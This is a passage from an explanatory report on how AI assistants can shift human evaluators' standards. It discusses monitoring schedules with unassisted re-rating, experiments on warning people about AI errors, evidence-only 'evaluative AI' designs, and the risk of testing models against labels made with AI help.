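An organisation can monitor drift in evaluators' standards by having them do some of their work without the assistant. Suppose ten screeners each assess 200 proposals a quarter. The software switches the assistant off for a random 10% of each screener's proposals, or 20 a quarter. Each quarter, all ten screeners also re-rate the same 20 old proposals without the assistant. They do the first round of re-rating before the organisation introduces the assistant, to provide a baseline for later rounds.

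As with any control items, the organisation should choose the old proposals by their features, not their past scores. It should include some that are much more original than complete and some that are much more complete than original.

The Duke study's figure for the typical error in a single score gives a rough idea of what this schedule could detect, under the same assumptions as before about how much the proposals vary. The figures for the weight of originality use all 40 unassisted judgments in each quarter.

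| Change from one quarter to the next | Smallest that stands out for one screener | Smallest that stands out for the team's average |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the old proposals | 1.0 point | 0.3 points |
| Weight of originality | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The team figures assume that all ten screeners drift by the same amount and that their errors are unrelated. Even under those assumptions, the schedule would detect a true change of exactly this size only about half the time.

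The screener in the earlier example could shift the weight on originality from 0.5 to the AI's 0.2 within a quarter, and the change would not stand out. A change across the team would stand out once it passed a little over a third of that distance. The schedule is therefore better for monitoring a team than for assessing one member, unless the organisation pools several quarters of data.

Scores can shift without any AI assistance, so to tell whether the assistant caused a change, the organisation would also need some screeners who never use it. Comparing ten of these screeners with ten assisted ones raises the smallest detectable difference in average scores to about 0.4 points.

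The schedule also can't show whether a change will last unless some screeners take a break from the assistant before they re-rate the old proposals. Screeners may be more careful when the assistant is off, or they may remember a proposal and repeat its old score. Alternating between two sets of old proposals each quarter would give them longer to forget.

Suppose an assessment takes 10 minutes with the assistant and 20 without it. A screener who used the assistant for all 200 proposals in a quarter would need 2,000 minutes. Under this schedule, the screener does 180 assessments with the assistant and 40 without it, which takes 2,600 minutes, or 30% more. Assessing all 200 proposals without the assistant would take 4,000 minutes.

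The unassisted work may keep screeners in practice, but there is little reason to rely on that, because the Polish doctors whose detection rate fell also worked without their AI on some days.

### Warning people about errors

Warning evaluators that the AI can be wrong takes much less effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings, with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants did the same made-up diagnosis task as in the pair's 2023 research, classifying 60 images of dark and light cells with advice from a simulated AI, then 25 without it. The AI was wrong about ten of the 60 images, and those ten all had the same 60/40 split between the two colours.

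In the first experiment, some students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither. The other two used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but never received the AI's advice. The table shows error rates on the kind of image the AI got wrong.

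| Experiment and group | First 60 images | Last 25 images, all alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

People who read about the risk of error repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes in all three experiments, including when they later worked alone. Telling people that 20% of the advice was wrong seemed to help more than telling them that 80% was correct, but the difference was not significant. The type of AI mistake, false alarm or missed case, also made no significant difference.

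The protection was far from complete. In the third experiment, people with both the warning and the AI made eight times as many errors on these images as people who worked alone from the start. After the AI was turned off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from the people who had never used it, while the unwarned group still did. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning worked, but the experiment supports that conclusion only weakly because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other at that stage.

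The last 25 images again included some with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which best test whether people had adopted the AI's standard. In the second experiment, warned people classified 59% of these images the way the AI's bias would suggest, compared with 66% for unwarned people. The first experiment showed a similar gap, but neither gap was significant. So warnings seem to make people follow bad advice less often, but there is little evidence that they stop people from applying a shifted threshold to new cases.

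Noticing the AI's errors isn't enough, either. The unwarned students in the first experiment estimated that 22% of its advice was wrong, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, but they still followed it the most.

Warnings can also put people off good advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias reduced trust in a model that was actually fair. Their own warnings did not have this effect, but their task was so easy that people hardly needed the AI.

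A useful warning is harder to write for grant screeners, because nobody can say what percentage of an assistant's views on originality are wrong. A warning could instead describe how the assistant's standards differ from the panel's, for example by giving more weight to completeness. The organisation would first have to measure how much weight the assistant gives each criterion, and the experiments don't show whether such a warning would work.

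### Showing evidence without a recommendation

An assistant can also list the evidence for and against each option and leave the decision to the evaluator. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this design, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), but accepted that recommendations may still work best for decisions made at scale. Those decisions may include much of the screening and labelling that organisations want assistants for.

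*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the design on 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts about each of four real people, such as age and education, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. One group worked alone, and four got different kinds of help from a simple statistical model. In the evaluative AI group, participants could click to see the evidence on each side. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

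| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate | Facts mentioned when explaining decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 | 3.1 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 | 2.0 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 1.9 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 | 1.6 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant. Participants using evaluative AI took significantly longer than those working alone, and only 63% of them opened the evidence for all four people. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit because each participant made only four estimates and the model was little better than the participants.

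Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards the New XAI* that evidence without a recommendation made decisions more accurate and reduced reliance on the AI, although people ignored good advice slightly more often. Participants sorted house prices into low, medium and high using six features, and they saw some of the evidence without asking for it. In a 2026 position paper, *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues still describe the approach as a long-term research agenda.

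The last column of Kornowicz's table shows that people with any kind of AI help mentioned fewer facts when they explained their decisions. This may matter more than accuracy for an evaluator's standard. These people may have considered fewer facts, or just written about the AI instead.

The evidence display also showed how much each fact had contributed to the model's estimate, which is close to showing people the model's weights. Hiding the recommendation therefore protects an evaluator's threshold, but not necessarily their criteria or weights. Withholding the reasons does roughly the reverse, protecting criteria and weights but not necessarily the threshold. At MIT Solve, it also made screeners less likely to follow GPT-4's recommendations. An organisation worried mainly about weights might do better to show evaluators only a score, after they have reached their own verdict, than to show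 them a list of evidence.

### Keeping assisted labels out of tests

Developers should not test a model against labels that people chose with that model's help. Such labels greatly inflated GPT-4's score in the vaccine study. This safeguard keeps developers from mistaking the model's standard for people's, but it doesn't protect anyone's standard from the model's influence.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* how large the error can become when an AI supplies all the labels. They used Umbrela, an AI judge of relevance, to reorder the results of search systems from a 2024 competition. The reordering improved the results according to human labels. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. The two sets of scores disagreed about which system was better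 in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the reordering.

They also quote the researcher Soboroff's warning that labels written by a language model make that model "a ceiling on performance". If a new system finds something the labelling model missed, the test counts that finding as a mistake.

Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping human annotators involved, or at least having several models vote and leaving out any related to the system under test. Unassisted human labels cost more, and a vote may not help much if the models make the same mistakes. Carry-over is a more awkward problem, because a rater who has spent six months with the assistant may produce labels close to its own even when it is switched off, and those labels will be recorded in the dataset as independent. Developers could record how much each rater has used the assistant and check whether heavy users agree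 with it more, although people who already agreed with it might also use it more.

### What shielded evaluators don't learn

Shielding evaluators from the assistant also prevents them from learning from it. For example, a Go player who had avoided the new programs to stay independent would probably have fallen behind.

Having evaluators work without AI on some cases can have little effect on their overall performance. If the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial had worked without the AI on a random 10% of cases and seen its analysis first on the rest, their average score would have been about 84% instead of 85%. Some designs may even avoid the tradeoff between performance and independence. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which explanations without recommendations led to better decisions and also helped people learn.

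An organisation can also tell screeners about specific problems the assistant finds, such as a missing budget or a mistake in the statistics, but hide its overall scores. Screeners can check these problems for themselves, and they don't see how the assistant trades originality against completeness. The separation won't be perfect, because repeated reports of missing budgets also suggest that budgets matter.

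Another option is to have a few people work entirely without the assistant for a year or more. They would preserve the organisation's earlier standard, including its faults. If that standard undervalued unorthodox proposals and the assistant's did not, they would report some of the assistant's better judgments as errors. Rotating people in and out of the group would give everyone a chance to learn from the assistant, but those who returned to the group might bring some of the assistant's standard with them.
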